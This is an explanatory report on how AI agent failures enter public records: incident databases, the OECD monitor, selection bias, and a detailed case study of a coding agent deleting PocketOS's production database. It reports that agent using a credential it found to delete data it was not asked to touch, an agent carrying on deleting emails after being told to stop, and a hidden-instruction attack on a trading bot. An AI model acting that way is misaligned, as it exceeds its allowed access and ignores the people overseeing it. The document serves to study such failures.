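# Public records of AI agent failures: what incident databases, court rulings, CVE records and company postmortems show and miss

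## What counts as an agent failure and how one enters the public record

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as a command line, a web browser, a bank account or another program's interface, rather than only producing text. Most agents today pair a large language model, which picks the next step, with ordinary software that carries it out and returns the result to the model. Companies use them to write and run code, answer customers and process paperwork. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, emphasizes autonomy in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, which describes agents as perceiving their surroundings, acting on them with some independence, using tools to reach a goal and adapting as conditions change.

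When an agent deletes the wrong files or sends money to the wrong account, outsiders usually learn of it from a public record. The record may be an entry in an incident database or a register of software vulnerabilities, a court ruling, a press report, a user's post, or a company's postmortem (its written account of a failure, the causes and the fixes). AI has no established counterpart to the agencies that investigate airliner crashes, so researchers work largely from these records. Which failures outsiders hear about depends heavily on people's reasons for making the records.

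### Why the whole system fails

Suppose a bicycle parts wholesaler gives an agent access to its accounting software and bank account, and a manager tells the agent to clear everything outstanding by Friday. The invoice folder also holds payment reminders. The agent mistakes 40 reminders for new invoices and pays €60,000 a second time.

The model misread the documents, but the loss also required a bank credential with no spending limit, software that files reminders next to invoices, a loose instruction and an office routine in which nobody approves payments. If any one of these had been different, the money would probably not have been lost. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed agent events, describes agent failures in general as "system failures".

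Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors stay the same from one use to the next and include the training data, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors vary by job and include the task, the available tools and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent takes in information, interprets it, decides and acts. They are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they arise from the other two. The wholesaler's agent made a cognitive error in a context that made it more likely. If the scaffolding had cut off the top line of each document, where the word "reminder" appeared, there would have been a system factor as well.

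One of their real examples is similar. In 2024, an agent used by Buck Shlegeris had remote access to his computer and changed the machine's configuration until it no longer worked. An account that covered only the model would leave out the access that made the damage possible.

### Incident, near harm and hazard

The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. To decide whether a system is implicated, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) asks editors to consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the only or main cause.

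The OECD's definition is narrower. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. It lists four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard.

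How these definitions classify the wholesaler's error depends on how it ends. If the money goes out and two suppliers cannot pay it back, the error is an incident under both definitions, since Perset and Aranda count financial loss as harm to property. If a bank clerk finds the batch odd, phones the wholesaler and stops it, the AI Incident Database still counts the error as an incident, in the form of a near harm, because someone outside the system prevented the loss. The OECD counts it as a hazard, a category that includes near misses.

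Suppose instead that the payment software's own duplicate check rejects the batch. Atherton and McGregor would usually exclude this because a built-in safeguard worked, while the OECD's definition of a hazard seems broad enough to include it. If a security researcher shows in a test that a forged reminder can trick the agent into paying, the event is again a plausible OECD hazard, but the AI Incident Database files it as an "issue". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that the database's editors created that category after a backlog of such submissions built up in their review queue. Kumar and colleagues classify events by outcome, as *realized harm* when a real party suffered the consequence and as *demonstrated capability* when someone only showed that it could happen.

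*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus definition of "incident" as of July 2025, and itself counts near misses as incidents. A researcher who downloads only the OECD's incidents will not get near misses such as the bank clerk's telephone call, while one who downloads the AI Incident Database will get them mixed in with real losses.

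### Who makes the records

Editors compile incident databases mostly from what others have published. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers' submissions and human review. The OECD's monitor uses news coverage, and *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models sort clusters of articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Editors do not independently establish the facts in either case.

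Judges write rulings to settle disputes, using the evidence the parties bring. The wholesaler's case would lead to a ruling only if someone sued and the parties did not settle. Vulnerability authorities issue CVE records, which are public entries that each give a unique identifier to one security flaw in one product. A misread reminder would not get a CVE record, because no product had a security flaw.

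Vendors publish postmortems and advisories, usually after customers have noticed a problem. They have the best evidence but also the most to protect. Atherton and McGregor warn that an institution's own documents can be authoritative about what it did and still self-protective about who was responsible. Customers post when they are angry or want to warn others. They know what they asked for and what they lost, but seldom what happened inside the vendor's software. Journalists are independent but often have only partial access or anonymous sources. Outside investigators, such as security firms and government testing institutes, can examine a system closely when they have access to it, but much of what they publish concerns failures they provoked themselves.

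### Six filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel of six filters that an incident must pass through to enter a public database. The wholesaler's double payment can be excluded at any of them.

*Detection.* Someone has to notice the harm. If the suppliers credit the extra money to future orders and the bookkeeper never compares the totals, nobody finds out.

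Someone has to attribute the failure to the AI agent. A bookkeeper who finds an agent's double payments in spring might see the firm's own login on the bank statement and blame a temporary clerk who left in December.

*Recording.* Someone has to write the failure down, and the document has to survive. A bookkeeper may suspect that an agent caused an error, but if the software deleted the transcript (the log of the agent's instructions, actions and tool results) after 30 days, she may correct the books and do nothing more.

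*Disclosure and reporting.* The record has to reach someone who will report it. The owner has the transcript but doesn't want suppliers or the insurer to hear about the failure, and the vendor offers a refund if the owner stays silent. To encourage reporting in aviation, the FAA, the US aviation authority, gives limited immunity from enforcement to pilots and others who report safety problems to a confidential system within ten days.

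Some laws also require AI incidents to be reported, but they add little to the public record. Mengesha and colleagues note that under the EU's AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to authorities who have no mandate to share them publicly. They also note that California's frontier AI law covers only a handful of developers and the most serious incidents, again without public disclosure. A wholesaler's invoice agent would very likely fall under neither law.

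A database has to capture the report, and it can miss one if the owner tells the story in a Dutch trade newsletter that no contributor reads. The pool of contributors is small. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most of those who described their habits said they submit what they happen to come across.

A report has to fit the database's definitions. Suppose a contributor submits a newsletter whose only account of the failure is that "the AI made a mess of our payments and cost us a week". An editor may reject this as ordinary friction. The editor may also accept it but not file it under agents, because Atherton and McGregor reserve that label for cases where the evidence shows consequential, multi-step action through tools or delegated authority, whatever the vendor calls its product. A search for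 agent failures would then miss the case even though it is in the database.

A worked example shows how quickly cases disappear. It starts with 10,000 double payments and, for comparison, 10,000 cases in which an agent running a shop's social media account publicly insults a named customer. All the pass rates below are invented. Each is a share of the cases that reached that filter, so the rates multiply.

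| Filter | Double payments: pass rate | Cases left | Public insults: pass rate | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 70% | 7,000 | 90% | 9,000 |
| Attribution | 50% | 3,500 | 90% | 8,100 |
| Recording | 60% | 2,100 | 80% | 6,480 |
| Disclosure | 10% | 210 | 50% | 3,240 |
| Capture | 50% | 105 | 70% | 2,268 |
| Scope | 80% | 84 | 80% | 1,814 |

For the double payments the product is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.0084, so fewer than one case in a hundred reaches the database. The two errors are equally common, yet the database holds about 22 insults for every double payment, although no single filter passes insults at more than five times the rate of double payments. This is selection bias, meaning that the recorded cases differ systematically from all cases. Mengesha and colleagues say that such biases "compound multiplicatively". They expect the most complete coverage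 for sudden, dramatic, plainly AI-related harm to English-speaking people who complain, and the poorest for slow and diffuse harm. Coverage of failures by back-office agents seems likely to be poor, even when the sums are large.

### Four questions to put to a record

An entry in a database shows only that someone said a failure happened. The AI Incident Database records allegations without adjudicating them, and Kumar and colleagues say that a quotation in their catalogue proves a source made a claim but does not validate every detail of it. A bank statement, an admission by the vendor or a court's finding is stronger evidence.

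The mechanism of a failure is the chain of steps from instruction to harm, including which files the agent opened, how it classified them, which tool it called and with whose credential. The transcript is the obvious evidence for these steps, but Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases usually lack both the transcript and the model's written reasoning, because reporting is voluntary and the material can be sensitive.

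Someone who knows every step the wholesaler's agent took may still not know why the payments happened, or whether a clearer instruction, another model or a repaired piece of scaffolding would have prevented them. Finding out requires documentation of the system and, ideally, the chance to run it again with one thing changed. Even a developer with full access may end up with only a hypothesis. Ezell and colleagues recount that when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering in April 2025, the company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

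*How often?* Here the difference between a count and a rate matters. A count is a number of recorded cases. A rate divides the number of failures by exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have happened. Mengesha and colleagues observe that a raw count mixes three quantities, which can be written as a product:

recorded cases = exposure × failures per use × share of failures that pass the filters

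Suppose agents process a million invoice batches in one year, fail on 1% of them, and 0.84% of those failures reach a database. That adds 84 records. The next year, agents process three million batches and their failure rate halves, but press interest doubles the share of failures that reach the database. That adds 252 records, three times as many as the year before, despite the lower failure rate.

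Mengesha and colleagues give a similar example, though it concerns chatbots, not agents. They looked at US conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures and market data, they estimated that the harmful conversations rose much less, from 2.4 million to 4 million. The conversations in which such a response could occur rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the estimated rate of harmful responses fell from 60% to 33%. These numbers are rough because they extend one company's data to the whole market, but the database count alone would have suggested that the chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

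The count itself can also be too high. The same search in the OECD's monitor returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general trend stories. Part of the reason is that the monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to enter as a separate event. The OECD has also reported that its count of incidents is rising while their share of all AI-related news events stays stable. That share is measured against news coverage, which need not grow at the same rate as use.

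Estimating change over time requires less information, provided the filters on which failures get recorded stay the same between the two periods. Estimating a failure rate requires a denominator, which better reporting alone does not supply. Aviation's confidential reporting system gives reporters immunity and has operated for decades, but Kumar and colleagues note that NASA, which runs it, states that its reports cannot be used to estimate how often such events occur.

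## The AI Incident Database: from news report to record

Airlines in the United States must by law report accidents and incidents to the FAA. AI companies had no comparable duty when Sean McGregor, a machine learning safety researcher, started the AI Incident Database, so the project began with failures that journalists and researchers had already written about. The project's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes how two researchers, Roman Yampolskiy and Catherine Olsson, supplied a set of links, from which Sam Yoon, a research assistant, drew keywords for Google searches. Yoon read the promising results on the first three pages and left out some hypothetical and academic cases and some that had caused no real harm. The project therefore asks readers to treat the collection as one of "public incidents", not of everything known to have gone wrong.

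The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, sponsored the work, and the AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020, according to its blog. McGregor set out its purpose in a 2021 paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*. Commercial aviation had become much safer partly because the whole industry could read about each failure, and McGregor wanted product managers, risk officers and engineers to be able to read about AI failures in the same way. But specialist teams investigate the failures in aviation's records, as Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights*, and the AI Incident Database has no investigators. The CVE system was another model for the database, according to Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI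 Incident Database*.

The Responsible AI Collaborative, which grew out of the project, now runs the database. McGregor, its executive director, and Daniel Atherton, its lead editor, are the only incident editors the database lists. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes, provides substantial support, including engineers.

### From submission to record

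Anyone can submit a report through a web form. Each report is a single source document, such as a news article, court filing or social media post. An incident is the editors' own short account of an event, with a numeric incident ID and one or more reports attached.

Suppose a trade newsletter publishes an article about the bicycle parts wholesaler whose agent paid 40 payment reminders as if they were new invoices, and a reader submits it. The reader enters the article's web address, title, author, date and full text, leaving out advertisements and menus, and proposes a date for the event. The form can fetch the text automatically, but Atherton and McGregor tell contributors to check the result against the source.

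An editor then searches for an existing record of the same event and, if there is one, adds the article to it as another report. A second newspaper's coverage, a later lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry does not create a new incident, so accounts of what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, should ordinarily share one ID.

If the event is new, the editor picks a baseline report, the public source that best establishes what happened. Atherton and McGregor prefer a primary document such as a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company disclosure, then independent reporting with clear sources. They rank a firsthand social media post last, for cases where it is the only direct evidence. Such cases may be common with agents, because the customer who lost the data is the person who writes about it. The deletion of the company PocketOS's database (Incident 1469) became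 known this way.

Next the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters. For the wholesaler the title might read "Bicycle Parts Wholesaler's AI Agent Reportedly Paid 40 Supplier Invoices Twice". Editors use "reportedly" or "allegedly" while the facts rest on a source's claim or a pending lawsuit, and keep the word after a settlement without an admission. They drop it when a court or regulator has formally found a violation, or when the company admits the event. Editors date the incident to the day of the harmful event if they can establish it. Otherwise they use, in order of preference, the date of a lawsuit, the first public report, or the article's publication.

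The editor also fills in four fields that let people search across incidents: the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the alleged harmed or nearly harmed parties, and the implicated systems. The wholesaler would appear as both deployer and harmed party. If the name of the agent's vendor is not in the newsletter, the editor is not allowed to guess it from market share or writing style, and can at most enter a class such as "generative AI developers". The record then lacks the name a researcher would probably want most.

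Suppose 500 other wholesalers use the same agent and it pays their reminders too. A *variant* is a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident and has substantially similar causes and harms. Editors can file variants under the existing record, so a count of IDs would show one incident. They may instead open a new ID when merging would hide distinct victims or a distinct response. If nobody knows which system was involved, Atherton and McGregor advise a looser link between the two records, because the editor cannot show that the system was the same.

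### Optional labels for harm and cause

Outside groups can attach further labels to the finished records. The two established schemes, which the database calls taxonomies, address different questions.

The harm taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates tangible harm, meaning observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, such as a rights violation, which often depends on social norms. Annotators answer many of its questions with yes, no or maybe. Under the AI Incident Database's copy of the instructions, they decide whether tangible harm occurred without considering whether an AI system was involved, so that doubts about the AI do not affect their judgement of the damage. Paeth and colleagues report that careful definitions reduced disagreement between annotators but did not remove it, partly because annotators have different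 cultural and personal experience.

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers the technical causes of incidents. An annotator records what the system was for, what technique it used and what went wrong, and marks each answer as "known" or "potential". The annotator also stores the supporting passage and a written reason for each answer. For the wholesaler, the goal (processing invoices) would be known. The agent's use of a large language model would be potential unless the article mentions one. "Misclassified a document" might be known, but "the scaffolding cut off the top line" could only be potential, because an outside expert would be guessing. Other experts can upgrade or downgrade a label as evidence arrives.

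The expert labels are the most useful feature in the database for anyone studying mechanisms, but they cover a minority of records. In 2024, when the database held more than 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 with CSET labels and 188 with GMF labels, at most 29% and 25%. Richards and colleagues write that no incident has speculative expert labels, which is inconsistent with the 188 GMF-labeled incidents. The GMF labels also suit only some incidents, because they describe technical failures and the database includes many cases, such as deepfake scams, in which the technology did what its user wanted.

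### What the numbers count

By mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The 123 named contributors behind most of its 5,866 submissions did not share the work evenly. The database's own leaderboard credits Atherton with 3,336 report contributions, about 57% of the total, and with 902 new incidents. The next named contributor, the former editor Khoa Lam, has 93 new incidents. (The two sources appear to date from about the same time, since both give 934 anonymous submissions.)

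The latest *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new IDs for May to July 2026 and ends at Incident 1618. The true number of incidents is probably a little lower, because editors retire IDs that turn out to be duplicates. The roundup for November 2025 to January 2026 listed 108 new IDs, and judging by the numbering, 109 were added in the next three months.

Yearly totals are calculated differently. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports in its AI Index that the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Booth (2026) cited the rising totals in *TIME* alongside the statement that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer. The totals would be weak evidence for that even if AI use had not grown. They change after publication because editors keep adding incidents to past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported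 artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes. For example, Incident 1476, a wrongful arrest in Maryland after a facial recognition match, dates from June 2021 but entered the database in the May to July 2026 batch.

Editors' research interests also affect the totals. While researching manipulated media around Kosovo's 2026 election, Atherton began looking for earlier cases that local outlets had covered and foreign ones had ignored. Judging by their titles, at least 15 of the 148 new IDs concern Kosovo. The search gave outsiders a record they would otherwise lack, but Atherton says such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs in a country. Someone who downloaded the data without reading the roundup might still conclude that AI harm was unusually common in Kosovo.

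A record also does not always represent a single event. Mengesha and colleagues inspected the 12 records from 2025 that matched their question about chatbots and suicide or self-harm. Six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite accounts of a wider problem. A language model estimated that the 12 records covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, nearly all of them from two of the composite accounts.

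### Two alternatives that rely on language models

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor begins with far more material and uses far less human judgement. Its supplier, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into "events". The monitor takes in those that carry AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. According to the OECD, the rest of the process runs as follows:

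1. A small language model (GPT-4o mini) reads each event's summary and discards those that look unrelated to harm. A larger one (GPT-4o) sorts the remainder into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
2. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the most common label among them decides the label of the event. If an event has three articles and two describe only a possible harm, it becomes a hazard.
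3. Another model (o3-mini) writes a title, a summary and details such as severity and country, using three articles from prominent outlets.
4. Software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar, and o3-mini judges whether the new event belongs with any of them.

Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor, ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database had. By mid-September 2026 the OECD's site listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports a monthly count of 435 at the start of 2026, more than the AI Incident Database's total for all of 2025.

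Part of the gap reflects wider coverage, since software can read news that no volunteer would come across. Part of it comes from splitting one event into several, since the similarity check in the last step can fail to link articles that appear after the monitor's four-day window to the earlier ones. Suppose a newspaper reports on Monday that an agent deleted a hospital supplier's order book, the vendor apologises on Wednesday, and the supplier sues three weeks later. The AI Incident Database would attach all three stories to one ID. The OECD's monitor would probably group the first two and count the lawsuit as a new incident. The press tends to write about serious incidents for longer, so the monitor is likely to overcount them more than minor ones.

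The monitor also includes material that human editors would hold back. The newest entry in September 2026 described a study by the startup Emergence, in which agents in a simulated environment developed their own shorthand. Atherton and McGregor would treat such a finding as an issue at most, since it involved no harm outside the test. The OECD displays a model-written reason for each label, so readers can see why an entry is there. Researchers can download at most 100 results at a time.

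MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to relabel the AI Incident Database's records. It assigns each incident a type of cause and a domain of risk, scores the severity of harm in ten categories, and indicates how much confidence the available information allows. Human annotators have applied labels of this kind to only a fraction of the records, while the tracker covers them all, which makes it convenient for sorting and comparing incidents. The labels are based on the same press reports, however, so a severity score for the wholesaler would depend on how thoroughly the newsletter described the losses. There is little evidence on how accurate such labelling is. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model for a related task, matching the database's incidents to two research questions, and its answers differed from those of human assessors no more than the humans differed from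 one another. They call this a sanity check because the comparison had too few data points to be statistically meaningful.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw material | Submitted reports, mostly news articles | News clusters from Event Registry | The AI Incident Database's records |
| Who decides what enters | Human editors | Language models | The AI Incident Database's editors |
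| Who labels the entries | Editors, plus annotators for some records | Language models | A language model |
| Coverage months later | Joins the existing record | Likely to become a new entry | Follows the AI Incident Database |
| Size in 2026 | 1,460 incidents by mid-year, IDs up to 1618 by the end of July | About 17,048 incidents and hazards by mid-September | Follows the AI Incident Database |

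### Bias, and what the press can teach

The database's editors, Atherton and McGregor, expect it to lean towards spectacular events and English-language reporting, as Mengesha and colleagues do. They add that it probably overrepresents wealthy countries and prominent companies, and underrepresents harm inside private organisations or from ordinary administration. They also warn against ranking companies by number of incidents. A company can have a high count because it sells many products, because editors once applied a tag too freely, or because someone merged two entries for the same firm.

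Paeth and colleagues describe problems that better coverage would not solve. Some harms have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components came into use, and an editor could defend one record for the whole affair or one for each family. Other harms may affect society without an identifiable victim, as when a recommendation system pushes election fraud claims towards people already inclined to believe them. Paeth and colleagues also distinguish facts that editors cannot obtain from facts that nobody can. The company may have the logs and keep them private, or it may never have recorded them. Even the company sometimes cannot be certain whether the harm would have happened without the AI system.

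Richards and colleagues concede that the database has fallen short of its original purpose. They accept that press reports seldom contain enough detail for a developer to avoid repeating a mistake. They cite one study that identified 24 sources of risk from public accounts of the first pedestrian death caused by an autonomous vehicle, but that study could draw on regulators' published investigations, which most incidents never receive.

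The database had tried to fill the gap by collecting official responses from developers and deployers. When Richards and colleagues examined all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025, they found 163 reports tagged "response" across 48 incidents. Only five of these met the database's own definition of an official response, including Microsoft's blog post about its chatbot Tay, which had posted racist messages within a day of its release. None of the five gave enough technical detail for others to learn from the failure. Most of the rest were reactions from victims, campaigners and lawmakers, or companies' comments to journalists, which often blamed a supplier or the user.

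They propose studying those reactions directly. News reports are a poor source on what happened inside a model but a good one on what a company told the press, what the victim demanded and whether legislators took up the matter. The records suggest that having an obvious culprit does not bring accountability. The developer and the deployer were the same organisation in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Both were unknown in 9.4% of all incidents and in 29% of those with a tagged response. Most incidents with no known developer or deployer involved deepfakes, and the lack of anyone to hold responsible seems to have moved parents, schools and lawmakers to act.

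That is a sound defence of the database as a source on public reactions, but the comparisons are fragile. The 33% and 29% are about 16 and 14 incidents. The finding that organisations get a more serious response than individual users rests largely on two Microsoft cases, one of which led to an internal inquiry and the other to a blog post. A response may also be missing only because nobody submitted it. One prolific contributor told Richards and colleagues that the search for more articles on an incident stopped when they added nothing interesting or time ran out. Selection also affects the recorded reactions, since a deepfake that provoked no outcry was less likely to reach a newspaper. Richards and colleagues acknowledge the sampling bias and limit their claims to the documented cases.

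Their approach helps explain who gets blamed when an agent fails, but not why it failed. In the cases where another business deployed a large technology company's language model, they found no response from the technology company. Many agents are also built with one firm's model inside another firm's product. If the pattern holds for them, the company that knows the model best will rarely add to the record.

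### How many records concern agents

Atherton's roundup sorts each of the 148 new incident IDs from May to July 2026 into one group, and 11 of them (7%) fall under "agentic systems, cybersecurity, and operational misuse". Not all 11 are agent failures in the ordinary sense, and at least six involve an attacker. In some of these, criminals used AI as a tool, for example to build phishing sites with Google's Gemini. In others, an outsider manipulated the system, as when a user of X reportedly used an instruction hidden in Morse code to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in tokens. In Incident 1471, an internal agent at Meta gave advice, after which unauthorised employees reportedly gained access to sensitive data.

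The clearest failure that no attacker triggered is Incident 1542, in which an agent built with OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, and carried on despite her commands to stop. The roundup has 15 records about Kosovo and very few about failures like the wholesaler's double payment. Atherton notes that editors processed several agent events from late July too late for this batch, so the next roundup should include more of them.

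Searching by tag does not give a reliable total either. The label "AI agent systems" is part of a vocabulary that Atherton and McGregor expanded in October 2026, and editors are not required to apply it to older records. Counts of tagged incidents will tend to be too low for earlier years, and may jump after October 2026 more because of the new vocabulary than because agents behaved differently. Readers who want only agent events can use dedicated registries, such as the one by Kumar and colleagues.

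Besides the attack demonstrations that editors file as issues, the scope rules normally exclude service outages without a documented serious consequence and errors confined to testing. These exclusions are reasonable for a database about harm, but they leave out much of what someone studying agents would want to see, such as an agent taking a company's website down for an afternoon.

For the agent failures that do enter, the standard fields cover who built the system, who used it, whom it harmed and what it was called. Turri and Dzombak (2023), in *Why We Need to Know More*, list "level of autonomy" among the details that the AI Incident Database could hold about a system, but it is not one of the fields editors complete for every record. No standard field covers:

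- which tools the agent could use, and with whose credentials
- what instruction it had received
- whether a person had to approve its actions
- how many steps it took before anyone noticed
- whether the damage could be undone
- whether an attacker was involved
- whether a transcript survives, and who holds it

Atherton and McGregor do ask editors to describe the authority that an agent exercised, such as deleting files or starting a payment. That information goes into the 500-character description, where readers can find it but can't easily sort incidents by it. Someone studying whether spending limits prevent losses like the wholesaler's could not filter for incidents in which the agent had a limit. They would have to read the articles attached to every payment case, and the newsletter may not have mentioned a limit.

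Adding a taxonomy for agents would be straightforward, since the platform already hosts schemes by outside groups, and GMF's distinction between known and potential causes would suit it well. Filling in the entries would be harder. A journalist can ask the wholesaler how much money went missing, but the agent's permissions are in the vendor's configuration, and the steps it took are in a log that the software may have deleted after 30 days.

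## The PocketOS database deletion: a failure known from the customer's account

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live data those businesses work from. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, made the failure public the next day in a long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, published its own account of the deletion a few days later. Crane is the only public source for what the agent did before it sent the deletion request.

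### Where Crane and Railway agree and differ

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a database. This required an API token, a string that programs use like a password to access Railway's servers. In a file unrelated to its task, the agent found one that PocketOS had created to manage web domains. It sent a single request with the token and the volume's identifier, and Railway's servers deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups.

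Railway's employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He reproduces the same request and confirms that the API deleted the volume at once, with no way to undo it, although customers had 48 hours to reverse a deletion made in Railway's dashboard. This is strong evidence, because Railway has its own server records and the admission is embarrassing. Abdelwahab also repeats that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that nobody had told it to delete a database. Railway's servers would have received only the request, so both points probably come from Crane.

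The two accounts differ on whether customers can limit a Railway token's access. Crane writes that every token has full powers and cannot be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab writes that a token can cover a whole account, one workspace, or a single environment within one project, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest access. He concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make these options obvious. Crane was wrong that environment limits did not exist. He may still be right that he could not have made an ordinary token for domain changes only, since Abdelwahab describes permissions that specific only for third-party apps.

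Crane based his account of the backups on Railway's documentation, which warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer.

Crane's post is inconsistent about Railway's response. It quotes a reply from the chief executive, Jake Cooper, that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", and later complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. Railway staff already knew it was possible. Eleven days earlier, in *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a customer on Railway's support forum had reported deleting the wrong volume through the same API call and asked for help. A Railway employee answered that the call deletes permanently and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The customer wrote "I deleted" and did not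 mention an agent, so this may have been a human mistake.

Crane's long post also blames Cursor and Railway while leaving out things that count against PocketOS. He said only later, in a reply to a critic, that his company's mistake was keeping a production key on its computer. Cursor's side is missing. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported when the data came back that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented.

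### The date and the recovery

The deletion happened on Friday, April 24, but some accounts, including ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), date it to "Friday, April 25", which was a Saturday. Crane wrote on a Saturday that it happened "yesterday afternoon", and he says that Railway had promoted its connector for AI agents on April 23, the day before the deletion. The error probably comes from combining the weekday in Crane's text with the date on his post, which the news site LatestLY gives as April 25.

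| Date (2026) | Event | Who asserts it |
|---|---|---|
| April 13 | Another customer loses production data through the same API call | The customer; a Railway employee confirms how the call works |
| April 24, afternoon | The agent deletes PocketOS's volume | Crane; Railway confirms the request |
| April 24, within ten minutes | Crane alerts Railway's managers on X | Crane |
| April 25 | PocketOS runs on a three-month-old copy, and Crane helps customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway cannot say whether it can recover the data | Crane |
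| April 27 | Cooper tells Crane that Railway has recovered the data | Crane, quoted by Tom's Hardware |
| April 29 | Railway reports that PocketOS has all its data back and that customers can now undo API deletions for 48 hours | Abdelwahab |

The recovery had two stages, which some reports treat as one. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, writes that PocketOS eventually got its database back from the three-month-old backup, but that was the stopgap over the weekend. The same article quotes Railway spokesperson Sarah Bedell as saying that Railway had restored the user's data. She attributed much of the delay to a support engineer who thought a colleague was already handling the ticket.

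Crane and Railway agree that the data came back, and Crane would have had good reason to complain if much of it had not. Neither published a comparison of the restored database with the lost one. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used. It could have been one of PocketOS's own backups, which had only looked unavailable, or an offsite disaster backup. Another Railway customer, docrocket-mad (2026), took the post to mean the disaster backups and asked for the same help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The difference matters because only the disaster backups would exist for a customer who had never set up backups. It is also unclear why the forum user on April 13, who did not have a post on X that millions of people had seen, was told only that the deletion was permanent.

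### What the databases kept

In May 2026, the AI Incident Database's entry for Incident 1469, *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* (2026), had one report attached, PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026). That article covers the main facts, including the recovery and Railway's part in it. By November 22 the entry had three reports, and its description mentioned that Railway helped recover the data and patched its safeguards. The three reports did not include Railway's own post or the later Tom's Hardware article on the recovery.

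The structured fields fit the event less well. The entry lists Cursor, Anysphere (which makes Cursor) and Anthropic as alleged developers, and PocketOS and Crane as deployers. It lists Railway's API as an implicated AI system, although the API is not an AI system, and it omits Railway from the fields for the parties involved. Someone searching the database for companies whose products contributed to agent failures would therefore not find Railway here.

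The entry's machine-assigned labels, which follow MIT's taxonomy of AI risks, list "AI" as the main cause. But Crane called Railway's failures arguably worse than Cursor's, because they affected every customer who kept production data on Railway.

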